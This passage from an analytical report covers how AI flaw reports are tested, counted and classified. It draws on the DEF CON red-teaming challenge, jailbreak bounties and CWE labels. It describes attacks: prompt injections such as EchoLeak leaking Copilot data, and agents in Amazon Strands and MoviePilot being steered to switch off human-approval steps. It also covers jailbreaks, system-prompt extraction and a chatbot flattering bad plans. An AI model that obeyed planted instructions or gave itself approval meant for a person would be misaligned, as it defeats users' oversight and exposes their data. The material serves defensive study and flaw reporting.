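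While judging the reports, the panel discovered that its own filter was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, rather than replacing the answer with a refusal, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. Most reports were about filtering, so many reflected this setting at least indirectly, though the participants could not see it. Someone who read only the reports might have concluded that OLMo needed more training in refusing. A fixed refusal message, a small change to ordinary code, would presumably have stopped some of the same failures, but McGregor and colleagues do not report how many.

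Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote the best single submission without using a jailbreak. He explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that he made progress once he realised he should attack the model card rather than the model. The card advertised broad abilities and did not mention legal advice. He asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and it produced confident summaries. He submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. The panel asked for 20, so he wrote 12 more about other invented documents.

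The panel then added a warning about professional advice to the card. The institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which the participants had not received. The warning may keep a careful lawyer from relying on OLMo, but it did not change the model's behaviour.

McGregor and colleagues point out that this approach allows every use until someone shows that it is unsafe. The vendor could instead list the uses for which it has evidence of safety and treat all others as unapproved. They think a mixture of the two is probably best. A list of approved uses would move the burden of proof from the reporter to the vendor, which usually has more data and money. It would also be awkward for companies that sell their models as general-purpose.

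### How many failures are too many

The organisers justified their stricter standard with some arithmetic: if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a person needs 100 guesses on average to find a failure. The chance of finding at least one failure in 100 prompts is one minus the chance that all 100 succeed:

```
1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63
```

So about 63% of people who each tried 100 prompts would have a failure to report, even if the model card were exactly right. For larger numbers of failures, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k failures, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 100 prompts fail:

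```
C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k)
```

Adding up the terms gives these chances. The last column shows the same calculation for a model whose true failure rate is 5%.

| Failures in 100 prompts | Chance at a true rate of 1% | Chance at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 63% | 99% |
| 2 or more | 26% | 96% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 88% |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 74% |
| 6 or more | 0.05% | 38% |

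Six failures would therefore be strong evidence that the documented 1% failure rate is wrong for this kind of prompt. Three failures would be weak evidence, and the company should respond by asking for more prompts. It shouldn't conclude that the model is fine, because a model that fails five times as often as documented will still produce fewer than six failures in most tests of this size.

The formula also assumes that the prompts fail independently. A hundred slight rewordings of one request will tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide much less evidence than a hundred different requests. This gave the panel a good reason to ask Shea-Blymyer for 20 unique prompts.

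### Prompts chosen after seeing the results

These calculations only work if the reporter chooses the prompts before seeing the answers and reports all of them. People who look for jailbreaks rarely work this way. Someone who tries 2,000 prompts on a model with a 1% failure rate should expect about 20 failures. If they submit only those, the report shows 20 failures out of 20, although the model is performing as documented. Stopping based on the results causes a similar problem. At the same failure rate, a tester who continues until the sixth failure will always get six, after 600 prompts on average.

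It is easier for a tester to choose the topic after seeing the results without noticing the mistake. According to Shea-Blymyer, OLMo's card included a promise that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. He wonders whether a refusal rate of 90% for questions about left-handed people would justify changing the card. Suppose the model's true refusal rate is 95% for every group. For any one group, the chance of ten or more failures in 100 questions is about 3%. But if a tester tries 30 groups and reports the worst one, the chance that it has ten or more failures is about 58%.

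Many honest reporters can together produce the same effect. If all 495 participants had each sent 100 prompts to a model with a 1% failure rate, about 314 would have seen at least one failure, and there would have been a 23% chance that somebody saw six or more. A company that hears only from people with striking results should discount those results accordingly.

The remedy is to test the claim on fresh prompts. The reporter can explore freely until they have a specific claim, such as "the model summarises laws that do not exist". They then write new prompts that fit the claim, run each one a fixed number of times, and count every result. A short test can be enough when the flaw is real. If the failure rate were 1%, the chance of two or more failures in 12 new prompts would be only about 0.6%. Shea-Blymyer's 12 extra prompts would be very good evidence if he chose them all before running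 any and counted those that didn't trigger the flaw.

Complete logs help too. The software at Generative Red Team 2 recorded every prompt and output, so participants could not hide the cases in which OLMo behaved well. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. A company that hosts its own model could keep similar records. Anthropic already requires people in its code bounty to tag their requests with their HackerOne name, which helps staff confirm reports. Staff could use the same tag to count unsuccessful attempts. They would still miss attempts made from an untagged account, so the company would be safer writing some fresh prompts itself.

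Someone also has to decide which outputs are failures, and a count of failures means little until the reporter and the vendor agree on that. Shea-Blymyer had to read each legal answer closely. The panel at DEF CON consulted legal experts, looked up whether chemical formulas were dangerous, and stopped accepting reports in languages other than English because it had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. Some outputs were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and others were taboo in one culture and normal in another.

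Large tests normally use another model as the grader, and its mistakes can easily outnumber the failures. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, present a draft jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests. They checked five candidate graders against a labelled set of 921 items. The one they chose missed 17.1% of the answers that broke the rules and wrongly flagged 29.7% of those that didn't. If a reporter used this grader on a model with a true failure rate of 1%, it would flag about 30% of the answers:

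```
0.01 × 0.829 + 0.99 × 0.297 ≈ 0.30
```

Correcting for known grader errors is possible, but too imprecise to be useful here. If the 29.7% were off by one percentage point, the corrected failure rate would move by almost two points, which is more than the rate itself. Goel and colleagues use the grader for the coarser task of sorting whole systems into five grades, and say it isn't accurate enough for a finished benchmark. For a flaw report, a person should read everything such a grader flags, plus a sample of what it passes.

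Their choice of prompts is a better example for reporters. They ran 1,200 fixed prompts without an attack, then applied every attack technique to every prompt, so nobody could select the combinations that happened to work. Across 39 text models, the average share of acceptable answers fell from about 80% to 60%. This is the right kind of comparison for a jailbreak report because it measures how many failures the technique adds to those that would have happened anyway. The grader's mistakes affect results both with and without the attack, so they may partly cancel out.

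### Recording enough to repeat the failure

A report about a model needs more than the version number and list of steps that are often enough for a software report, because the same prompt can produce different results in different contexts.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model and exact version | A company can update a hosted model without telling its users |
| Settings | Randomness in choosing words and extended reasoning modes both affect the answer |
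| System prompt | It can change what the model refuses |
| Tools and permissions | An agent's failure may depend on a web page it read or on its ability to send email |
| Access route | A website, a programming interface and another company's product may add different instructions and filters |
| Full conversation, date and number of attempts | Earlier messages can cause the failure, and only the number of attempts gives a rate |

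Reporters often can't fill in the whole table. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of hosted models usually can't see the version, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem once the vendor has fixed it. Filters can also be hidden. No participant at Generative Red Team 2 could have recorded the WildGuard setting, so the vendor has to add such details when it receives the report. For large tests, Goel and colleagues would also keep the grader's configuration, since a new grader can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same.

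In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots as proof of having got past its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. In sensitive areas such as biology, the system automatically switches to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a tester could honestly credit an answer to the wrong model. Anthropic added that the outputs from Fable 5 contained only general, publicly available information. It may well have been right on both points, but readers could not check either one from screenshots. The independent panel that Cattell and colleagues propose would be useful in such a dispute.

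Rerunning a prompt exactly as recorded won't produce the same answer each time, because model output is usually partly random. A reporter should run the prompt repeatedly and give a count, such as 7 failures in 20 attempts. A company that tries the prompt once and sees a normal answer has not refuted the report, since with a true failure rate of 7 in 20, a single attempt will give a normal answer 65% of the time.

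### What jailbreak bounties ask for

Failure rates matter less when one failure is enough to do the damage. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker only needs to succeed once, so any number of bad answers above zero could arguably mean much the same risk. Complete, correct instructions for a weapon are dangerous even if the model refused the previous 500 requests. Companies that pay for jailbreaks in these areas therefore ask reporters for one technique that works on a fixed set of questions, rather than an estimated failure rate.

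Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early version of this test. The company gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and 183 people actively took part. A jailbreak counted as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also used ten questions. It offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all of them from an empty chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 for doing so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and accepted attacks on only one product, Codex Desktop. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

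These rules prevent most of the selection problems. The company picks the questions, so the reporter can't keep only the ones that worked. Starting from an empty chat rules out help from earlier messages, and requiring a single prompt makes it unlikely that the answers are unrelated accidents. But a pass is still weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a prompt works on each question half the time, independently, it will pass all five questions in about 3% of runs and all ten in about 0.1%. A reporter who can keep trying will pass all five after 32 runs on average. To tell this prompt from one that nearly always works, the company has to count the failed runs or repeat the test itself.

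The fixed set also excludes some dangerous findings. A technique that reliably gets one detailed answer about one pathogen fails the challenge, although OpenAI may pay a smaller award for partial success. A narrow jailbreak can be proven as well as a broad one, though breadth is reasonable to reward and also affects severity.

OpenAI's minimum success rate of 50% for hijacked agents is hard to check with a short test. In ten attempts, an attack that works 30% of the time has a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times, and one that works half the time has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. The threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but it is high for a security problem. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 10% of the time and is sent to ten people has a 65% chance of hijacking at least one of their agents.

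A reporter may also need to show that the jailbroken model revealed something important. The report behind Fable 5's suspension came from Amazon researchers, who bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government responded with export controls, which lasted until June 30, and Anthropic suspended access for all users because it could not check their nationalities in real time.

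Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these comparisons are right, the report of the bypass did not show that attackers had gained any new ability, although the bypass was real and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it. Anthropic has since added this test to its draft severity scale, which measures a jailbreak against the tools attackers already have.

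Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this result, and its comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, not everything the technique might have made possible. But the method is sound and doesn't depend on the vendor. Before filing a report, an outsider can give the same task to a few older models and include their answers.

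## Classifying AI reports with the software weakness list

Once a company has confirmed a report, an analyst decides what kind of mistake it shows. For software, the usual reference is CWE, which has had an entry for machine learning since 2018 and now has four. These entries suit some AI reports well. For many others, analysts choose a label that describes how the attacker got in but gives an engineer little idea of what to change. A company that counts such labels will learn which attacks are common, which is much less useful for redesigning a product than knowing the underlying mistakes.

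### Levels and permissions

CWE has four levels of detail, which MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* defines. They differ in how much an entry specifies about the mistake, such as the faulty behaviour, the resource it affects, and the language or technology involved. A pillar is a broad theme. A class usually specifies one or two of these things, a base two or three, and a variant three to five. One branch of the tree shows the difference:

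| Level | Entry | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | 707, improper neutralization | The program fails to make data safe before using it or passing it on |
| Class | 74, injection | Another component treats part of the data as special |
| Base | 94, code injection | Outside input becomes part of code that the program runs |
| Variant | 95, eval injection | The program gives outside input to a function such as `eval`, which runs text as code |

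An engineer who receives the label 707 has almost nothing to go on. One who receives 95 can search the source code for `eval`.

Each entry also has a rule about mapping, which means using the entry to label a real vulnerability. MITRE may allow mapping, allow it after careful review, discourage it or prohibit it. It prefers mapping to bases and variants, and prohibits mapping to views and categories because these are only collections of entries. Analysts confused categories with classes so often that MITRE renamed categories "groupings" in version 5.0, released in October 2026. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) also lists common labelling mistakes, such as choosing an entry that is too broad and describing the impact instead of the weakness.

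### The four AI entries

In April 2026, version 4.20 added view 1448, which lists 17 weaknesses that matter for AI products. Thirteen are ordinary software mistakes, such as running with unnecessary privileges or failing to check whether a user may do something. The other four make up category 1446, described in MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*. MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* lists three of the same four, so the boundary between general and AI-specific weaknesses isn't firm.

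| Entry | Mistake | Level | Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1039 | The product misrecognises input that someone has altered to fool it | Class | Allowed with review |
| 1426 | The product doesn't properly check what a generative model produces | Base | Discouraged (April 2025) |
| 1427 | The product builds prompts in a way that lets outside text pass for the developer's instructions | Base | Allowed |
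| 1434 | The product runs a model with settings that cause too many errors | Base | Allowed |

The oldest entry is 1039, *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*. It covers cases such as altered road signs that a self-driving car misreads, and MITRE later extended it to chatbots. It has no more specific entries beneath it. MITRE suggests that this may reflect a lack of research on classifying such weaknesses, and asks analysts to look for the original mistake before they settle for 1039. The possible origins MITRE lists are too little training data, too little testing and "choices made during optimization", which is hard to turn into a task for an engineer.

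Entry 1426, MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, is much easier to act on. Its example is a program for using ChatGPT that checked its input but not the model's answers, so an answer could put a working script into a web page. A developer can fix this with the same encoding used to protect other web pages. In the April 2025 version, however, MITRE discouraged mapping to the entry because it expected to revise the text and analysts often misread it.

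Most prompt injection reports end up under CWE-1427. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes two invented programs that show how much the fix can vary within this entry. The first prompts a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers the user enters. A user who adds a request for a pirate poem about a parrot also gets the poem. The developer can fix this by accepting only the letters CWE, a hyphen and digits, since no instruction fits that format.

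The second program is a joke-telling agent that has a secret token in its system prompt and reveals the token when a user asks for it. MITRE's first remedy is to add an instruction telling the model to refuse such requests. MITRE adds that confirming this has eliminated the behaviour requires thorough testing and continuous monitoring, and it recommends a design that keeps secrets out of the prompt. That design is the better repair because it leaves the model with no token to reveal.

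MITRE rates cleaning up user input as a highly effective defence for CWE-1427. That rating is right for the first program, where valid input has a strict format. But an email assistant has to accept ordinary prose, in which a planted instruction looks like any other sentence, so the rating seems much too optimistic for many products people attack.

The last entry, 1434, covers settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. MITRE's *Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters* describes a programming assistant whose owner raises the temperature from 1 to 1.5. The assistant then recommends software packages that don't exist more often, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under a name it tends to invent. The setting is a real cause that an engineer can change, but lowering it only reduces the error rate, and finding the best value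 takes testing. As of version 4.18, in September 2025, MITRE knew of no clear CVE example. It suspects that reports name the resulting damage rather than the setting, or that outside researchers can't see the settings.

These entries give conflicting guidance on how to label a jailbreak. Under 1427, MITRE warns that a jailbreak may have a different root cause. Under 1039, version 4.20 gives jailbreaking a chatbot as an example and adds that this is "better known as prompt injection attacks". Under 1426, MITRE calls prompt injection an attack that works against many weaknesses, and recommends command injection, number 77, for most cases. It still recommended this in April 2025, although it had added the more specific 1427 in November 2024.

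MITRE acknowledges in version 4.20 that common attacks on AI are still difficult to tell apart from the weaknesses that make them possible. When a technology is new, researchers usually study attacks, impacts and defences before root causes. MITRE also observes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. In many prompt injection cases, the only new feature is that a model's output carries the dangerous input to the vulnerable component, such as a program that runs any text it receives.

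### Technique, risk, harm and cause

Part of the confusion comes from lists that look alike but sort different things. The email assistant that forwards private mail to a stranger has a place in all of them:

| Sorted by | Example of a list | Entry for the email assistant | Mainly useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack technique | MITRE ATLAS, NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection | Planning tests |
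| Product risk | OWASP's top ten for language models | Prompt injection | Deciding what to review first |
| Harm | AIAAIC's list | Loss of privacy | Judging who suffers and how |
| Cause | CWE | Perhaps missing authorisation | Changing the product |

ATLAS is MITRE's collection of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Prompt injection appears under four of its five headings for generative AI: loss of availability, loss of integrity, loss of privacy, and misuse. An attacker can use the same technique for all four purposes, so neither the technique nor the goal identifies a particular mistake in the product. The report leaves out failures that involve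 no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, so a chatbot's invented court cases would have no entry.

OWASP's list mixes attacks with developer mistakes. Its 2023 edition ranked prompt injection, an attack, first and insecure output handling, a mistake, second. This may not matter to a manager deciding where to send reviewers, but it should matter to someone counting root causes, because one incident can involve both.

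Of the four kinds of list, only one sorted by cause identifies what an engineer should remove. Nobody can stop attackers from trying indirect prompt injection, and "loss of privacy" could require many different repairs. "The assistant can email any address without the owner's approval" describes a condition that a developer can change quickly. An entry on a list of causes can still fail to identify what to remove if it only renames the attack, as CWE-1427 nearly does.

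### Four reports side by side

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how far the labels help.

| Report | What happens | Label | Cause or route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434 | Opening a model file runs code hidden in it | 502 fits best | Cause |
| Amazon Strands, CVE-2026-78379 | A prompt gets round the human approval step | 1427, chosen by Amazon | Route |
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | A planted email makes Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data | Several fit | Depends on the label |
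| A typical jailbreak, no CVE number | A model answers requests that its training should make it refuse | 1039 at best | Neither |

PyTorch is a popular library for building and running models. Its function for loading saved models had a restricted mode that was supposed to make untrusted files safe to load, but a specially made file could still run code in that mode. This mistake fits entry 502, deserialization of untrusted data, in which a program rebuilds objects from a stored file without making sure that the result is safe. The flaw doesn't depend on the model's learned behaviour, and the same attack could work with a file containing other kinds of data, so the software process from the first section applies unchanged.

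Strands Agents Tools is an Amazon package that lets a model run commands and code. A person is supposed to approve dangerous actions first. According to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page of a public vulnerability database, a crafted prompt could make the model set the `non_interactive` parameter to true, which skipped the approval. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.0 and published the CVE record on August 3, 2026. Three weeks later, Amazon published a second record. GCVE says it covers a prompt that skipped the approval for a different tool by passing a similar parameter through a third tool. Amazon classified both vulnerabilities as CWE-1427.

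The attack certainly came through the prompt, but the approval step failed because the model could switch it off. It would have failed just as badly if the model had set the parameter by mistake, with no attacker present. Number 15 on the list, external control of a system or configuration setting, seems closer to the cause. Classifying the report that way would also lead to a useful search for every tool that lets the model choose whether to ask a person for approval.

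The same mistake occurs outside Amazon. MoviePilot, an open-source media program, had an agent that could run operating system commands. An attacker could plant text on a web page instructing the model to call the command tool with `confirm_dangerous` set to true, and the program accepted that setting as confirmation. VulnCheck, which published the record, also chose 1427. The three descriptions share a more specific class, in which a model can give itself the approval that a person was supposed to give. An analyst who read only the labels would miss this and conclude that the products need better protection against malicious prompts.

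EchoLeak is harder to label. An attacker sent the victim an email containing hidden instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with private documents and put some of the private data into a web address that the victim's software contacted automatically. At least three conditions made this possible:

- Copilot put a stranger's email and private documents into the same prompt.
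- The model followed instructions in the email.
- The software contacted an outside address that the model had written.

Removing any one of the three would have stopped this attack. The second matches CWE-1427, although MITRE warns that indirect injection may need another label. The third is closer to CWE-1426, since the product should have checked the address before using it. Developers can change the first and third in ordinary code, but David C doubts that the second will ever have a complete fix. Which one counts as the root cause depends on what other failures removing it should prevent. Blocking outside addresses would prevent many leaks, but a planted email could still make Copilot give its user a false summary.

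MITRE already uses the term "chain" for a set of weaknesses that an attacker must reach one after another. One of its examples for CWE-1427 is a library that turns questions into database queries, in which prompt injection leads to code injection (CWE-94). Engineers would learn more from a label for every weakness in the chain than from a single number, and they could then break the chain by fixing a weakness they know how to address.

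A typical jailbreak fits the list worst. The user writes the request openly, and the model doesn't have to treat it as the developer's instructions for the jailbreak to work, so CWE-1427 is the wrong label unless the technique relies on that confusion. If the safeguard was a classifier, CWE-1039 identifies the part that failed to recognise a harmful request but doesn't explain why it failed. If the safeguard was the model's own training to refuse, it is doubtful that CWE-1039 identifies even the part that failed.

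### Which AI failures get a CVE number

The CVE Program published guidance on AI-related vulnerabilities in February 2025, and MITRE refers analysts to it. Analysts can decide many cases using only the program's general definition of a vulnerability. For example, a model that writes out dangerous instructions usually falls outside that definition because it doesn't leak the product's secrets, change its data or stop its service, even if the instructions cause serious harm elsewhere.

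In practice, the boundary depends on who applies it. In March 2026, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published CVE-2026-4399 for a chatbot called Millie. A user could phrase questions so that it gave prohibited answers or did unrelated tasks at the company's expense, which is very close to a jailbreak. GCVE lists it under label 1427 with a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. In November, VulnCheck published a record for an assistant that revealed its hidden system prompt to a logged-in user, a finding that Anthropic's programme excludes. CVE counts therefore can't show how common jailbreaks are, because they mostly reflect which organisations chose to issue a number.

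The number of records under CWE-1427 is growing quickly from a low base. GCVE listed 19 in mid-October 2026, and *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, listed 29 in mid-November. Some of these began as bounty reports. For example, CIRCL links to a HackerOne report for a flaw that let an attacker read a private GitLab issue through prompt injection. The records range from a leaked system prompt to full control of a computer, so the total alone is a poor guide to what to build.

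### What bounty hunters find in open-source AI software

The best numbers on ordinary weaknesses in AI products come from Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, a poster at an IEEE security conference. They collected 6,427 reports from huntr, a bounty platform for open-source software that has specialised in AI projects since 2023. The total includes reports about other software, which they used for comparison. These were the most common labels for the AI projects:

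| Label | Share of AI vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 22, path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 11.3% |
| 284, improper access control | 7.6% |
| 400, denial of service | 5.9% |
| 78, operating system command injection | 5.5% |
| 79, stored cross-site scripting (planting a script in a web page) | 4.2% |

All five existed long before language models. Ayala and Garcia point out that some, such as denial of service, don't match OWASP's top ten machine-learning risks, and they plan to build a taxonomy of root causes and symptoms from the reports themselves. Starting from the reports seems right, because a team that wrote its threat model from the OWASP list alone could spend months on exotic attacks without checking its file paths.

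The poster's evidence is too narrow to show that AI vulnerabilities in general are ordinary. Huntr pays for faults in code repositories, so its reports can't be used to measure how often hosted models follow instructions planted in text or give dangerous answers. The five labels also cover only 34.5% of the AI vulnerabilities, and two of them are too broad to identify a specific mistake, since CWE-284 is a pillar and CWE-400 is a class.

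Ayala and Garcia found that projects had fixed 50.5% of the AI vulnerabilities that had a severity rating, compared with 99.7% of those in the comparison reports. They take this as a sign that AI vulnerabilities are more complex to patch. But the AI reports date from September 2023 to February 2025 and the comparison reports mostly from the two years before, so projects had less time to fix the AI vulnerabilities. The platform may also have changed which reports it made public. Path traversal is no harder to fix in an AI project than elsewhere, so time and publication rules seem at least as likely as complexity to explain the gap.

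The National Vulnerability Database, the American government's catalogue, was missing 44.4% of the AI vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, partly because of a backlog that began in 2024. Label counts based on that database alone would have left these out.

### How often analysts agree

Analysts sometimes choose different labels even for ordinary software, as NIST and Microsoft did in the comparison in the first section. To measure agreement on AI reports, two analysts would have to label the same cases independently. The published records provide only indirect evidence, but it suggests that agreement would be low wherever analysts can label either the attack or the mistake.

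Some records already have two labels. Eclipse Theia, a programming tool, let a malicious code repository replace the AI's system instructions with the attacker's own. GCVE lists this flaw under both 1427 and 829 (inclusion of functionality from an untrusted source). Label 829 is more useful because it points to a repair, which is to stop loading instruction files from repositories the user hasn't approved. The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, a programming agent, has 1427 and 349 (acceptance of untrusted data along with trusted data). Counting only the first label on each record would include 829 for Theia but miss 349 for DeepSeek-Reasonix.

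Other labels look plainly wrong. The tracker vuln.today lists a flaw in a Johnson Controls installer under 1427, but the flaw involves no language model. The installer can load an attacker's file in place of the real one, which belongs under 427, so someone may have typed an extra digit. GCVE uses 1039 for a way to bypass the policies of Snort, a Cisco engine that inspects network traffic mostly by written rules. The AI entries have only a few dozen records, so a handful of such mistakes can distort a trend.

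A proper study should also correct for agreement by chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Suppose two analysts each label 100 AI reports, and each calls 90 of them prompt injection and 10 missing authorisation. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree on 82% of the reports, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 86%, kappa is only (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. They would agree that authorisation was missing in just three reports, although each found ten such cases.

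Broad labels produce high raw agreement in this way. Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't show that the labels help with repairs, since two analysts can agree every time that an attacker used prompt injection without either knowing what to change.

### Whether models need classes of their own

Jonathan Spring of the American cybersecurity agency CISA titled a talk listed for the 2026 VulnCon conference "AI Systems Are Software Systems". MITRE cites the talk and takes a similar view of its own list. It treats a weakness as a potentially insecure behaviour, and it makes little difference to MITRE whether the behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or training data. The evidence for this position is good for the software around the model. Thirteen of the 17 weaknesses in MITRE's AI view are ordinary software weaknesses, the huntr reports contain many familiar mistakes, and the PyTorch and Strands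 flaws both have causes that a programmer can find in code.

Some of that evidence is circular, however, because bounty and CVE rules mostly exclude failures that don't resemble software vulnerabilities. The position is also more useful as a definition than as advice. A trained model is software, but an engineer can't open a file and find the line that makes it accept a jailbreak.

The violated security property, meaning whether someone read, changed or blocked something without permission, is useful for deciding whether to accept a report but is a bad way to group causes. Most of the bounty policies that Piao and colleagues studied treat this property as the only thing that matters. The PyTorch and Strands flaws both let a stranger run code on someone else's computer, but one needs a safer way of opening files and the other needs an approval step that the model can't skip. At the fictional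 shop company, three SQL injections with the same cause violated three different properties. The property also helps little with invented court cases, where nobody has broken in.

The case for separate classes is strongest for failures such as these and for jailbreaks, where the surrounding code may be working as its developers intended. CWE has one abstract entry for misrecognised input and nothing more specific below it. Version 5.0 lets MITRE record AI life-cycle phases such as training, and CIRCL's copy of CWE-1427 already names training as one place where the weakness can arise. This is an improvement, but training covers a very large part of a model's development.

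New names alone won't help much. An analyst could apply "insufficient refusal training" to every jailbreak without learning anything, because the only evidence for it would be that the model failed to refuse. With "missing authentication", an engineer can see that the code lacks the check, then add it and watch the attack fail. To justify a class for learned behaviour in the same way, someone has to identify a condition in the model or its training, show that it was present in the reported cases, and show that changing it prevents them. Until then, it is more accurate to file such reports by what the model did, on what kinds of input and how often, and to leave the cause field empty.

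## Finding the cause of a failure inside a trained model

When the invented shop's search box leaked orders, an engineer could find the line of code that joined a customer's text to a command. A trained model has no such line, because training adjusts its numbers together over a vast set of examples, and each answer depends on a great many of those numbers.

Engineers can still look for causes by changing one factor, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the failure rate changes. If it does, that factor is a cause of the failure under those conditions. Software engineers do this too when they switch to a parameterised query and check that the attack no longer works, but they usually need only one run before the change and one after.

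With a model, each side of the comparison takes many runs, and small effects take a lot of them. Suppose a model fails on 10% of attempts and an engineer suspects that some change would halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the engineer needs about this many attempts with the change, and as many again without it:

```
(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431
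```

Holding everything else fixed is often harder than collecting the runs. Deleting a sentence from a prompt also makes the prompt shorter, so a careful tester would run a control that instead deletes an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Isolating one change is even harder when comparing last month's model with this month's, because the company has probably changed dozens of things between them.

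### Several causes and no root

These experiments can also end without a single culprit. Suppose a company makes two changes to how it trains a chatbot, then measures how often each version praises a user's obviously bad plan:

| Version | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 2% |
| Change A only | 4% |
| Change B only | 3% |
| Both changes | 20% |

Each change looks nearly harmless when tested alone. When both are present, removing A lowers the failure rate by 17 percentage points and removing B lowers it by 16. These reductions add up to 33 points, but the two changes together added only 18, so there is no sensible way to assign each a share of the increase. Both fit the definition of a root cause, since removing either would prevent most of the failures. The company has to choose between them on other grounds, such as the benefits of each change.

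Ordinary software also has cases like this. EchoLeak needed three conditions, and removing any one would have stopped it. But an engineer can list those conditions by reading how the product works, whereas nobody would have guessed the 20% in the table without training the version with both changes.

### Where a cause can lie

Companies usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes answers of its own, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The company then adds safeguards and puts the model into a product with particular tools and permissions. A failure can have causes at any of these points:

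| Level | Test that would establish a cause there | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Train again with the suspect examples removed, or with missing ones added | The developer, or outsiders if the data and training code are public |
| Training objective and rewards | Train again with one reward changed | The developer |
| Failure to separate instructions from data | Put the same words in the user's request, then in a document the model reads | Anyone who can write prompts |
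| Safeguard settings | Run the same prompts with a filter on, off or set differently | The company that runs the filter |
| Deployment and permissions | Take away a tool, a network connection or a permission | The company that runs the product, and sometimes its customer |

The tests in the last three rows can take just an afternoon. Those in the first two may require retraining a large model, which is expensive, so developers often have to use smaller models or a short extra round of training instead. This probably distorts the record of causes, because a company that runs only the cheap tests will find most causes in prompts, filters and permissions, even if most are elsewhere.

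Outside reporters usually see only outputs. They can vary the prompt and may find that removing one phrase stops the failure. That phrase is a cause by the definition above, and a useful one to know, but the attacker controls it, so the developer can't remove it. The developer needs to know what in the model or product lets the phrase cause the failure. At Generative Red Team 2, participants submitted many prompts that got harmful answers, but only the organisers could find out that the filter was passing harmful requests back to the model.

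### An early explanation of jailbreaks

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the most influential causal account of jailbreaks, proposes two ways in which safety training fails. It traces both to data and training, so they are candidate root causes and not just names for attacks.

They call the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and they penalise it for refusing harmless ones. An attacker can exploit this by adding an instruction that looks harmless but is hard to follow while refusing. The second is "mismatched generalisation". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

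If this account is right, the two causes should need different fixes. Adding more varied examples to the safety training should reduce failures from mismatched generalisation, but do less about a conflict between two goals the developer deliberately trained into the model.

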